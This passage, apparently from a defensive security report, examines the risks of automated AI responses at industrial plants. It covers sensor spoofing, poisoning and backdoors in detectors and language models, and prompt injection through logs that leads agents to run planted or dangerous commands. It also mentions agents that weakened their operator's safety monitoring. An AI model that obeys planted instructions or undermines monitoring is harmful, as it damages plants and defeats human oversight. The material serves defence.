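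In six simulated grids of 14 to 200 buses, more than 95% of these false sets passed the residual test when the alarm was set to reject 5% of genuine readings. A learned detector, which checks how well a neural network can reproduce the readings, let through even more. Xiao and Weng suggest that this is because the detector doesn't use the physical model directly.

Both detectors measure how far the readings lie from the set of physically possible readings. False data inside that set has a distance of zero, so a better algorithm of the same kind would not detect it either. However, the simulated attacks shifted the estimated state across the whole grid, so a real attacker would need to alter readings in many places at once. Keeping the grid's layout secret now looks like weak protection, but controlling who can change the readings still matters a great deal.

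Liu and colleagues also mention that control-room staff usually take part in decisions based on the estimate, and that experienced operators may notice when something is odd. A pipeline that acts on the estimate without approval removes this safeguard, so an error that operators might have questioned goes directly to a breaker or pump.

### Attacks on learned detectors

Neural intrusion detectors, unlike the residual test, do not use an explicit physical model. In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on a laboratory plant that mixes liquids from two tanks in a third, with a real Siemens controller. The attacker was a learning system that earned rewards for disturbing the process and lost them when a detector was likely to flag the disturbance, so it learned to keep its disturbances small and well timed.

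Recall is the share of attacks that a detector flags. The five detectors had a recall of 84% to 99% against a crude attack that disturbed the process at random. The learned attacks reduced recall by 17% to 28%, to around 70%, when the attacker knew nothing about the detector, and by 29% to 69% when the attacker had partial knowledge. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, including the features it used, the attacks reduced recall by as much as 99.95%, to almost zero.

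Only about half of the detectors' alarms were correct against the attacker with no inside knowledge, compared with 82% or more against the crude attack. These shares depend on how much attack traffic a test contains, so they will differ at a working plant. A pipeline that isolated a machine at every alarm would have missed many attacks and interrupted a lot of normal work.

Pasikhani and colleagues then retrained the detectors on the learned attacks. This helped somewhat against attackers with no or partial knowledge, but recall against an attacker with full knowledge rose to only 5–8%. The best combination of defences they tried flagged 52% of attacks on average. They studied how to hide an attack and did not test detectors based on fixed physical relationships, so their results provide little evidence about how easily someone could make such detectors raise a false alarm.

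The quieter attacks did modest damage, putting the process about 3% off its targets, compared with 9% for more aggressive ones. But a 3% error could cause trouble at a water plant that doses chlorine if it persisted unnoticed alongside other errors, and the attacks in the test also aimed to wear out valves over time. The plant should keep the details of its detector confidential, but if it buys a widely sold product, it should assume that a capable attacker can study a copy. More importantly, it should never treat the absence of an alarm as proof that the process is healthy.

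### Stuxnet and replayed readings

An attacker can record real sensor data and replay it instead of calculating false data. The security researcher Ralph Langner analysed Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013). According to MacSurfer's summary of his findings, an early version recorded 21 seconds of readings and replayed them to engineers in a loop.

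According to a technical account on Quotables (2018), the attack code sat inside the controller, between the electrical inputs and the plant's own program. It passed all signals through unchanged until the process met certain conditions, then began the attack and fed the recorded loop to the rest of the system, including the SCADA screens in the control room.

Replayed readings pass a residual test because they were recorded together during real operation and are consistent with one another. An AI that took its data from the infected controller would have received the same replayed readings as the engineers, so it would not have provided an independent check. A gauge with its own cable to the control room would have provided one.

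Real sensors are slightly noisy, and 21 seconds of noise never repeat exactly, so software can check for a looped recording of sensor readings by searching for repetition. An attacker can get around this check with a longer recording or added noise. It is harder to make a recording respond when somebody changes the process.

### One sensor and an automatic response

The Boeing 737 MAX accidents are the best-known case of an automatic system acting on one false reading, though no attacker was involved. The aircraft's MCAS software pushed the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, seemed too high. AVweb's *Lion Air* explains that the software took this angle from only one of the aircraft's two sensor vanes.

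On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air flight from Jakarta crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Keneally (2019) reports in *Indonesian aviation authority releases report on the Lion Air crash* that maintenance staff had replaced a sensor vane the day before, and nobody noticed that the new one was off by 21 degrees. Some months later, a second 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed with 157 people on board. Pilots of both aircraft had struggled against MCAS, an automated flight-control system, according to The Phnom Penh Post's *Damning report issued Lion Air crash*. Regulators grounded the whole fleet.

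The sensor was one of many causes. Bellamy (2019) reports that the Indonesian investigators named no single cause and listed 89 findings, including poor training, incomplete reporting of faults and weak oversight of the design. But reliance on one sensor was among the nine contributing factors that Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) quotes from the final report.

The same aircraft had nearly the same emergency a day earlier. Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) describes how the bad reading immediately set off the captain's stall warning, along with airspeed and altitude warnings, and MCAS then pushed the nose down. Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS, so the crew did not understand what was happening. A third pilot, riding in the cockpit as a passenger, seems to have been crucial in helping them.

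One faulty vane caused several warnings. At a water plant, a false level reading could similarly set off a high-level alarm and a mass-balance alarm and raise the AI's anomaly score, and an operator might mistake these for three independent pieces of evidence. The approval screen should therefore show which sensors each warning depends on.

Comparing the two vanes would have revealed a large disagreement. That would have been a good reason to stop the automatic nose-down command and leave the pilots in control, even though the comparison could not have shown which vane was right. With three sensors, software can usually also identify the faulty one.

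The more an automatic response can do, the more reliable its sensors need to be. AVweb, citing *The Seattle Times*, reports that Boeing raised the largest single MCAS movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees after the US regulator had approved the system, and did not report the change. Relying on one sensor may be tolerable for a small correction but not for one four times as large. A plant that lets its pipeline slow a pump should reassess the sensors before letting it stop the pump.

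### Forged network evidence

A pipeline that monitors the network relies on evidence that an attacker can falsify without touching a sensor. The sender of a data packet writes its source address, and many networks do not check it. Attackers can also falsify log files, and text they plant there can steer a language model that reads it.

In October 2024, an attacker used forged addresses against Tor, an anonymity network that runs on volunteers' computers, called relays. *Defending the Tor network*, by gus (2024) of the Tor Project, explains that the attacker sent connection requests that appeared to come from the relays. These requests set off automatic complaints to the relays' hosting companies, some of which blocked or suspended the relays. *Censorship attack against the Tor network*, by Osservatorio Nessuno (2024), reports that the attacker targeted decoy computers and networks whose intrusion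 detection sends such complaints. Most of the accused relays had sent no such traffic.

The attack took only a few relays offline for a while, and Tor's users noticed nothing. But the attacker managed it without breaking into any of the relays, just by provoking other people's defences, which accepted the source address as genuine.

At the water plant, an intruder in the office network could send suspicious packets with the only HMI's address as their source. A pipeline that isolates machines by source address would then cut off the operator's view of both tanks. In a system like Le and Stadler's, forged traffic might raise the engineering workstation's packet counts until the rule resets the workstation.

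Security staff have known about this problem for a long time. *NIP Attacks in the Bud*, an old trade article in Network Computing, advises readers to keep automatic blocking off until they know exactly what it will block. It recommends blocking a single packet or connection instead of an address where possible, and keeping any block on an address brief. Above all, it advises against blocking an address because of packets that don't belong to an established connection. Another Network Computing article gives the example of an attacker who forges packets from every address of a large internet provider, so that the victim's defence blocks all of that provider's customers.

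The advice about established connections works because replies go to the forged address, so the attacker normally never receives them and cannot complete the exchange that opens a connection. An attacker inside the plant's network may be able to intercept the replies, which makes the advice less effective there.

Networks can also reject forged addresses at the source. A 1998 recommendation asks internet providers to accept only packets whose source address belongs to the customer sending them. Active Countermeasures' *TOR Network DOS Attack* (2024) notes that this was still not universal practice 26 years later. A plant can act without waiting for the providers by dropping any packet that arrives from the office side with a control-network address, and by tying the address of each HMI and PLC to one socket on the network switch. An attacker would then have to take over the HMI or the switch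 to make an attack appear to come from the HMI.

### What each defence stops

No single check covers both aims and every kind of false data. The practical way to judge a defence is by what an attacker would have to control to defeat it.

| Defence | What it stops | What an attacker must control to defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse sensors | A fault or attack that affects one type of sensor or one data path | Sensors of each type, and the paths their data takes |
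| Median voting | Any false value from one sensor out of three | Two of the three sensors, or a part they share |
| Authenticated data | Messages forged or changed on the network, and old ones if each message carries a counter | The device that creates the message, or its secret key |
| Physical consistency checks | Readings that contradict the flows, the pumps or the recent past | Every reading in the comparison, or enough time to stay within its tolerance |
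| Active probing | Recorded readings that do not respond to the plant | The readings, plus a way to imitate the plant's response in time |

Median voting takes the middle value of three. For readings of 120, 101 and 99, the median is 101, and it would still be 101 if the first meter read 1,000. The average is much easier to move, since an attacker who raises one meter from 100 to 140 brings it to 113, past the trip limit. *Data Injection Attacks on Smart Grids with Multiple Adversaries* (2016) notes that the usual least-squares estimate for grids also has no robustness to outliers, so it depends on a separate test to remove them first. An attacker who controls two meters can move the median too, for example to 120 by producing readings of 120, 121 and 99.

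Many protective systems decide whether to trip by a vote among their sensors instead of combining the readings. If a system trips when at least k of its n sensors report danger, an attacker must control k sensors to fake a danger and n − k + 1 to hide one.

| Rule for stopping the pump | Sensors needed to fake a danger | Sensors needed to hide one |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors reads high | 1 | 2 |
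| Both of two sensors read high | 2 | 1 |
| At least two of three read high | 2 | 2 |

Of these rules, only two-out-of-three prevents a single spoofed sensor from either causing a false trip or blocking a necessary one. The choice of rule also affects how often ordinary sensor faults do either. But this comparison assumes that the attacker has to break into each sensor separately. If all three sensors send their data through one PLC, the attacker needs to compromise only that PLC, as in Stuxnet, and if they share a maintenance password, the password is enough.

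Agreement between sensors is stronger evidence when the sensors are of different types. A tank might have an ultrasonic sensor above the water, a pressure sensor at the bottom and a float switch with its own wire to the pump. One software flaw is unlikely to affect all three, and the float switch has no software at all. But different types of sensor disagree slightly even when they work, for example when foam distorts the ultrasonic reading. The plant has to tolerate these differences, so a careful attacker can falsify readings by amounts small enough to be accepted.

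Authentication adds a code to each message that only the holder of a secret key can produce. This would stop an attacker from changing readings on the network between sensor and control room. On the 737 MAX it would not have helped, because a correctly connected vane would have sent an authentic message with the wrong angle. Malware inside a controller can also alter readings before the controller adds the code. Many OT devices cannot authenticate messages at all. Nozomi Networks' *NIST 800-82r3 Guide to OT Security* says that encryption and cryptographic checks are often limited on these devices, and that some still use insecure protocols.

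A plant that can protect only a few meters should therefore choose the ones whose protection would expose false data. *Vulnerabilities of Smart Grid State Estimation against False Data Injection Attack* (2014) describes earlier work that looked for this set. Protecting one of the three level meters is enough. If an attacker cannot change the third meter, adding 20 to the other two gives readings of 120, 121 and 99, and the residual norm is 17.6, far above the threshold. In a grid, readings from the protected meters must be enough to determine the whole state, so that any undetected attack would have to change at least one of them.

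Physical consistency checks compare readings with what the process can do. Suppose tank 1 has a floor area of 50 m², takes in 100 m³ of water an hour and delivers 40 m³. Its level should rise by 60 ÷ 50 = 1.2 m an hour, or 20 cm in ten minutes. If the sensor shows a rise of one metre in that time, the tank would have to have gained 50 m³ of water, but the flow meters show a gain of only 10 m³. The pipeline should not stop the inlet pump on that reading alone.

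To defeat the check, the attacker has to falsify the flows as well, in the right proportion, which is the a = Hc attack again. He can also introduce the error slowly. If the plant tolerates a mismatch of 2 cm every ten minutes, a false drift can reach 12 cm in an hour and 1.2 m in ten hours. A second check over the whole ten hours would catch this, but it can't be very strict because meter errors also accumulate. If the inlet flow meter reads 2% too high, the calculated volume after ten hours is 20 m³ too high, which is equivalent to 40 cm in the tank.

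Forecasts and rate-of-change limits are simpler versions of the same idea. *Impacts of Bad Data on the PMU based Line Outage Detection* (2015) notes that a control centre would doubt very large false values because it can predict the demand on its grid. Pasikhani and colleagues suggest fixed limits in the PLC as cheap alarms that engineers can understand. Such limits force an attacker to make smaller or slower changes, which gives operators more time.

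Active probing means making a small change to the process and checking that the readings respond. The water plant could reduce the inflow by 50 m³ an hour for two minutes at an unpredictable moment. The flow meter should drop at once, and the tank should end up about 3 cm lower than it otherwise would. A 21-second loop of recorded readings would show neither effect. To pass the check, the attacker has to notice the probe and calculate a believable response while it is happening. Malware in the controller could do this, but it is much harder than playing a recording.

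Probing disturbs a process that may be working perfectly. It also takes minutes, and the overflow attack in Abbas and colleagues' test left less than seven seconds to respond after the alarm. A plant therefore has to probe at intervals during normal operation, so that it has recent evidence about its sensors when an alarm arrives. It should skip the probe when the tanks are low or the fire service is drawing water.

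### When the readings disagree

A failed check means that at least one reading is probably wrong, but it does not show whether the plant is in danger. An attacker can also exploit the pipeline's reaction to the failure. If the pipeline shuts down whenever the three sensors disagree, he can cause a shutdown by spoofing one of them, and the other two no longer offer any protection. If it stops acting whenever they disagree, he can spoof one sensor to disable the automatic response and then open a valve.

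A reasonable compromise is to suspend only the automatic actions that depend on the disputed readings. When the level sensors disagree, the pipeline could lose its authority to stop pumps or reset PLCs but still be allowed to block an unknown laptop. The float switch doesn't use those readings, so it would still stop the inlet pump before the tank overflows. Meanwhile, somebody has to find out which sensor is right, which at a small waterworks may mean walking to the tank and reading the gauge. If the walk takes ten minutes, the float switch must be able to protect the tank for at least that long.

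## Checking whether the model can be trusted

Accurate sensors don't protect a plant if somebody has tampered with the model that interprets their readings. A compromised model is one whose behaviour an attacker has changed, either through its training data, weights or updates, or through text that it processes as instructions. (Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers, adjusted during training, that a model uses to turn input into output.) These routes differ mainly in what the attacker needs access to. A supplier can also cause similar damage by accident.

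| Route | What the attacker has to reach | What could happen at the water plant |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Public web text, a shared data set, or a sensor whose readings the plant uses for retraining | The detector learns to accept a false tank level |
| Backdoor | The training data or the training process | The detector passes any traffic that carries a chosen marker |
| Altered weights | The model file, at the supplier, in transit or on the plant's server | The plant runs a different model from the one it tested |
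| Bad update | The supplier's release system, or nothing if the fault is a mistake | Both operator screens crash at once |
| Prompt injection through logs | Any service that records what strangers send to it | A language-model agent carries out a repair that the intruder suggested |

### Why accuracy tests miss a trigger

A backdoor is a hidden rule inside a model. The model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual packet setting, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. Jean and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, write this as:

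f(x + δ) = y

Here f is the model, x is an ordinary input, δ is the small change used as the trigger, and y is the output the attacker wants. If y is "normal", the pipeline misses a real threat. If y is "fault", it wrongly acts on a healthy system at a moment the attacker picks.

Suppose a supplier tests an intrusion detector for the water plant on 10,000 records of network traffic, and it labels 97% of them correctly. The trigger is an odd combination of packet settings that appears in one ordinary record in a million. The chance that at least one test record contains it is:

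1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

Even if one does, it adds a single mistake to about 300 others, but the attacker can put the combination into every packet he sends.

Tests on industrial models confirm that a backdoor may only slightly lower performance on clean data. Jean and Kuniyilh trained a fault detector on a simulated power network. Its accuracy on clean data was 84% with the backdoor and 87% without it. *Continual Backdoor Training in IoT/CPS* (2026) reports a similar gap for a classifier of data from connected devices. The classifier's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.91 on clean data with the backdoor and 0.94 without it, but it dropped to about 0.7 when the data contained the trigger. A buyer who has only the backdoored version would have nothing to compare it with and would see a detector that works reasonably well.

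Both attacks needed a lot of access. Jean and Kuniyilh's attacker poisoned at least 10% of the training data and could take some part in the training. The other attack poisoned 20% of one class of data. An employee of the supplier could do this, and so could someone who publishes a data set that suppliers use.

### Poison in public text

Language models learn from text that anybody can publish, so an attacker may not need access to the supplier. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) measured how many poisoned documents an attack requires. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document paired a trigger phrase with gibberish, to teach the model to produce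 gibberish after that phrase.

Souly and colleagues found that the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but 100 were not enough. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. The result was the same when the researchers poisoned the later training of a finished model, whether they mixed in 1,000 clean examples or 100,000. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the text, which would make large models harder to poison.

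Gibberish in a control room would be a nuisance, but it would not open a breaker. The experiment also left out the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, which might have removed the backdoor. (In a separate test, more training on clean text slowly weakened one.)

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested both points in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical notes and stated that a certain kind of file path calls for a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's website.

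When these documents made up 0.1% of the text, the largest agent issued the command for 92.7% of the prompts that contained such a path. A prompt counted as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries, so the average success rate for a single try could be as low as 8%. An attacker may well get 32 tries, because a working agent encounters the same path repeatedly. Without the trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples. They averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model, so ordinary testing did not reveal the problem.

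The trigger could be any path that included a chosen company's name, even a path that the poisoned documents never mentioned. The victim's own computer therefore supplies the trigger. For a water utility, the equivalent might be the name of a pump in its control system. An attacker could find that name in a public tender.

But 0.1% is a lot of poison, about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and a rarer trigger, the agent issued the command for only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Teaching a model to take a harmful action seems to require more poisoned documents than teaching it to produce gibberish. Worryingly, the attack's success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion, and commercial models are far larger.

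A plant that buys an assistant can ask for a provenance record, which lists the base model, the data used at each later stage, who labelled that data and what the supplier changed afterwards. The plant cannot inspect the web text the assistant was trained on, and the record doesn't prove that this text was clean. Even a filter that removed 99% of 500,000 poisoned documents would leave 5,000, twice as many as Hu and colleagues used in their smallest attack. Provenance records help more with small detectors, because an engineer can check their few data sets. If somebody later discovers a poisoned data set, the records also let the plant find out quickly which of its models used it.

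### Detectors that learn from the plant

Pumps wear out and demand changes with the seasons, so operators often retrain a detector on the plant's recent readings. An attacker who controls a sensor can use the retraining to change what the detector accepts as normal.

Suppose the detector at the water plant raises an alarm when the level reading for tank 1 differs from its prediction by more than 10 cm, and it retrains every Sunday on the readings that raised no alarm. An attacker wants it to accept a reading one metre below the true level, so that the pump keeps filling a full tank. Lowering the reading by a metre at once would set off the alarm, but if he lowers it by a further 8 cm each week, each retraining moves the prediction down with it, and after 13 weeks the detector accepts an error of 1.04 metres.

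Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, tested poisoning on data from a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore. Their simulated attacker controlled one level sensor, knew everything about the detector, and wanted it to ignore seven attacks that would overflow a tank or run it dry. When the detector looked at very short stretches of readings, the simpler of two poisoning methods succeeded for all seven attacks, using one to 11 poisoned samples each. With longer stretches, it still succeeded for six but often needed many more samples, up to 39. Each additional sample takes time, during which an operator may notice the drift or a real change in the plant may undo it.

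Halving the alarm threshold also made several attacks harder or impossible, because every poisoned reading has to stay below it. On this data set, Kravchik and colleagues could have cut the threshold to a quarter of its original value without causing false alarms, but few plants will be able to lower theirs that far.

*Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), an earlier test on the same data, found poisoned readings that worked for only four of ten attacks and concluded that detectors of this type are hard to manipulate. However, the two tests used different selections of attacks, and in the later one, changing the settings was enough to turn success into failure. A plant should therefore not rely on either result for its own detector.

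A simple precaution is to keep a copy of the original detector and never retrain it. In the example, each new version differs from the last by only 8 cm, but after 13 weeks it differs from the frozen copy by more than a metre. The gap may have a harmless cause, such as a new pump, so an engineer has to look at it before the new version goes live. The plant can also replay a fixed set of recorded attacks after every retraining and reject any version that has stopped detecting one of them.

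### Searching for a hidden trigger

Searching for a backdoor by trying every possible trigger is impractical. If a trigger consists of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion combinations, and a computer that tried 1,000 a second would need about 4,000 years. Researchers have therefore looked for traces that a backdoor leaves inside the model.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that uses three traits of backdoored models. A poisoned model tends to repeat fragments of its poisoned training examples when somebody prompts it with the special markers that structure a conversation. The scanner collects these fragments and searches them for likely triggers. It then tests how each candidate affects the model, since a real trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes the output much less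 random. The candidate doesn't have to be exact, because part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), this scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models that gave a fixed response to their trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. That clean sample is small, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on it. Microsoft adds that the scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot check a model that a plant reaches only through a supplier's online service. Microsoft also says the scanner works less well when the trigger leads to varied outputs.

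Suppose one downloaded model in 100 has a backdoor. If the scanner misses five of 41 poisoned models, as it did in the test, a clean result lowers the chance that a model has a backdoor to about one in 800. This assumes the attacker did not plan for the scanner. If the attacker can evade it every time, the chance after a clean result is still one in 100. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a different method, which reads part of the trigger from the weights without running the model. It worked on all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but on none of 16 whose creator had adapted to the method.

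Some methods can only narrow the search for a backdoor's trigger. For one backdoored model in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the top results were phrases related to the trigger, but none of them activated the backdoor. A tester could still use those phrases as a starting point for finding the trigger.

Plants can also test for triggers that would be useful against them in particular. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that behaves normally until the system date reaches 2026, then also makes a hidden call that sends out login credentials. A test run before 2026 would have missed this call unless the tester moved the clock forward. A water plant could test its model with future dates, the real names of its pumps and controllers, and the settings it uses during maintenance. A model that passes these tests may still have a trigger that nobody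 thought to test.

The scanners for language models don't apply to the small neural networks that often serve as intrusion detectors. Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, developed a method for these. Their detector reads 121 features of each traffic record, and the trigger is a value in the packets' time-to-live field, a counter that limits how far a packet can travel. For each record, the method calculates what each feature contributed to the verdict:

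φ = β × x

Here x is the feature's value and β is the weight the network in effect gave it for that record. The method then groups records with similar contributions. Records with the trigger tend to form their own group, in which one feature contributes far more or less than usual. An analyst examines that feature and, if it looks malicious, removes the connections through which it acts.

Høyheim and colleagues report that this removed the backdoor without harming the detector's normal performance. The method works only if the analyst has data that contains the trigger, although 1% of the records was enough in their experiments. A plant that trained its detector on a downloaded data set has that data, but one that bought a finished detector would have to get it from the supplier. The analyst also needs to know the network well, because a legitimate feature can also dominate a group.

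### Signed files and staged updates

An attacker who can write to the model file can change the weights or replace the whole model after the plant has tested it, without poisoning the training data. Microsoft warns that the file may also carry ordinary malware, which runs as soon as a computer loads the model. A malware scanner is the right tool for detecting this malware, and a file format that stores only numbers removes much of the risk.

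Digital signatures let a plant detect whether a model file has been altered since the supplier signed it. The supplier calculates a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. Before loading the model, the plant's software recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signature with the supplier's public key. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so the check fails. The plant should repeat the check every time the model starts and keep the trusted public key where somebody who breaks into the model's server cannot replace it.

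The signature should cover everything that affects the pipeline's decisions, including thresholds, the list of tools and the standing instructions to a language model. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) cites an attack on Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, that a check on the weights would have missed because the attacker didn't change them. The attacker instead altered an extension for a popular code editor so that it instructed the assistant to delete stored data, shut down servers and remove user accounts.

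A valid signature shows who released a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is safe. A supplier can unknowingly train a model on poisoned data, or make a mistake, and still sign the result.

In July 2024, a trusted defensive tool caused one of the largest computer outages on record, with no attacker involved. The US security company CrowdStrike sells Falcon, software that runs deep inside Windows so that it can stop attacks. Early on 19 July (UTC), the company sent out a small file describing new kinds of suspicious behaviour. The file required Falcon to check 21 inputs, but Falcon supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing input, it accessed memory outside the valid range, and Windows crashed.

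CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed treatment and some emergency call centres lost their systems. Many of the computers crashed again whenever they restarted, so staff had to repair them one at a time, and recovery took days.

CrowdStrike normally released new versions of its software in stages, but it sent files of this kind to every customer at once. It checked the file with an automatic validator, but a fault in the validator let the file pass. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the machines first and waited an hour, the same mistake would have crashed roughly 85,000 computers. It has since started releasing these files in stages and given customers more control over when they receive them.

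The water plant should never update both of its HMIs on the same day. If the first one crashes after its update, the operator can still see the tanks on the second. Similarly, a new detection model can start by only sending alerts, and regain the authority to block connections once it has run for a while without trouble. This also reduces the harm from delay, because staff learn about new threats at once, although for a time a person has to respond to them.

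Staged release works best against faults that appear quickly. It would have contained the CrowdStrike crash, but a two-week trial would not reveal a backdoor triggered by next year's date.

### Instructions in the logs

Prompt injection can mislead a language model without any change to its files. Logs are a convenient route for attackers because they record text that outsiders send. If someone tries to log in to the plant's remote-access page with an invented user name, the system logs the name even though the login fails. An attacker can use that name to write a message to the model that will later read the log.

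Two studies from 2026 measured how well this works. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) had a small model, GPT-4o mini, do a security analyst's work of labelling log entries as harmless or malicious, summarising them and recommending a response. They tested four types of attack, all of which added text to the malicious entries, against four levels of defence. Each combination of task, attack and defence used 200 artificial log entries, 120 of them malicious. The table gives the average success rate for each defence, followed by the rate of the most successful attack on each task.

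| Defence | Average over all attacks and tasks | Best attack on labels | Best attack on summaries | Best attack on recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Log fields marked as untrusted data | 17.3% | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Marked fields, plus a filter for suspicious phrases | 13.2% | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Marked fields, plus a fixed set of permitted answers | 11.8% | 33% | 38% | 20% |

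Without a defence, text that falsely claimed to come from security staff made the model label 68% of the malicious entries as harmless. Blunt orders to ignore previous instructions never changed a label, and neither did text made to look encoded. These failed attacks lower the averages, but an attacker would choose a method that works. The strongest defence is therefore less reassuring than its 11.8% average suggests, because one attack still spoiled 38% of summaries with that defence in place.

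An intrusion usually leaves more than one log entry, which helps the defender. If ten entries each had an independent 68% chance of being labeled harmless, all ten would be mislabeled only about 2% of the time. But the chances are probably not independent, because text that causes one wrong label is likely to cause another. The model may also leave the attack out of a summary without labeling it harmless, so software that only looks for wrong labels would miss most of these failures.

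Pandey and Bhujang's model could only give advice, but Shah tested agents that could also run commands. He hid instructions to run harmful commands in 32 realistic cloud logs and error reports. He then asked eight models to investigate and fix problems, and gave each model every log or report five times. His software intercepted the commands, so nothing was damaged. The share of trials in which a model's first dangerous command exactly matched the planted one ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2% for Llama 3.3 70B, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 8.8% and GPT-4o at 52.5%.

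Telling the models to report their findings and not carry out any fixes reduced the rate at which they ran the planted command to below 2% for all but Llama, which still ran it in 30% of trials. That is a strong argument for using such a model only as an adviser, but an operator who wants an automatic response cannot give this instruction. Microsoft's commercial filter for prompt injection flagged only one of the 32 texts and Google's flagged none, although both recognised the same texts outside a log. An instruction to run a repair looks like normal operations work when it appears among timestamps and error codes.

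Several of these models are old, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3, which date from 2024. Neither study covers models released in the second half of 2026. In Shah's test, the newest models were among the most resistant. Plants may still run older models, however, because a small model on a local server keeps sensitive data on site, and operators rarely replace equipment that works.

A model that resists planted commands can still be unsafe. In 160 trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command as written, but in 19.4% of them it ran a different command that Shah classed as dangerous. Zero successful attacks in 160 trials is also consistent with a true success rate of up to 2.3%. If the rate were 1%, an attacker who planted 100 texts would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

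Some models did harm without any attack. Shah's tests included ten ordinary logs with no planted instructions, some of which described repairs that staff had completed. Llama ran dangerous commands in 44% of the trials with these logs, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 18%. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring with no attacker involved.

### Keeping data apart from instructions

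Text in a log can mislead an agent without giving it orders. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) studied agents that diagnose and repair faults in IT systems. Their attacker, an outsider who can use only the system's public website, sends requests designed to fail. The resulting errors set off an alert that starts the agent. They also leave text in the logs that gives a believable but false explanation of the fault and suggests a harmful repair, such as installing an older version of a program, one with a known security hole.

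The agents adopted the harmful repair 90% of the time on average across 180 trials, which covered three applications, two types of agent and two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1). Conventional prompt injection never worked in the same setting, and the agent often recognised it as an attack. The false explanation worked because it looked like an answer to the problem the agent was already trying to solve.

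Human approval might not have stopped the attack. The agents sometimes added accurate details of their own, such as the exact version of the server software, which made the false diagnosis more convincing. At the water plant, a proposal to reset PLC 1 could include the correct model number and program version and still be based on a sentence written by an intruder.

Pasquini and colleagues propose a defence called AIOpsShield, which removes outsiders' text before the agent sees it. Before the agent goes into service, a program enters a unique test word into every public input of the system and then searches the logs for it. Outsiders can write wherever the word appears, so the software makes a template for each such log entry. From then on, it replaces the outsider's text with a neutral label, such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that one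 user caused several errors. People can read the original log when they need to.

The defence stopped every attack when the tests were repeated, and the agents still diagnosed real faults about as well as before. It is more convincing than a filter because it doesn't have to recognise an attack. But it covers only the inputs found during setup, and some logs have no regular structure for a template to match. It also doesn't protect against a malicious tool or a poisoned model.

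The software is also harder to use for threat response. An agent that repairs faults can usually do without the text that users typed, but an agent that looks for intruders may need that text as evidence. If the software replaces a malicious database command with a label, the language model can no longer see that the command was malicious.

A plant can stop intruders from writing sentences for the language model to read by having a conventional detector, which cannot follow written instructions, read the original text instead. The detector reports a category such as "suspected database attack". The model receives that category, the time and a neutral label, but not the text. The model loses some detail, and the detector's own weaknesses remain. If something still gets through, checks on each command and limited access rights can contain the damage.

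Pandey and Bhujang also recommend that a model cite the log fields behind any judgement that an event is harmless. The water plant could apply the same rule to disruptive actions and require at least one piece of evidence that no outsider can write. The text "PLC 1 needs a reset" in a log message would not be enough. A changed fingerprint of the controller's program, read directly from the controller, would be much better evidence, unless the attacker controls the PLC.

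## Setting the threshold for action

Even with accurate sensors and a sound model, the pipeline only produces a score, and somebody has to decide how high that score must be before the pipeline acts. This threshold depends on how rare real attacks are and how much harm a wrong action would do, and a supplier's accuracy figures include neither.

### Why most alarms are false

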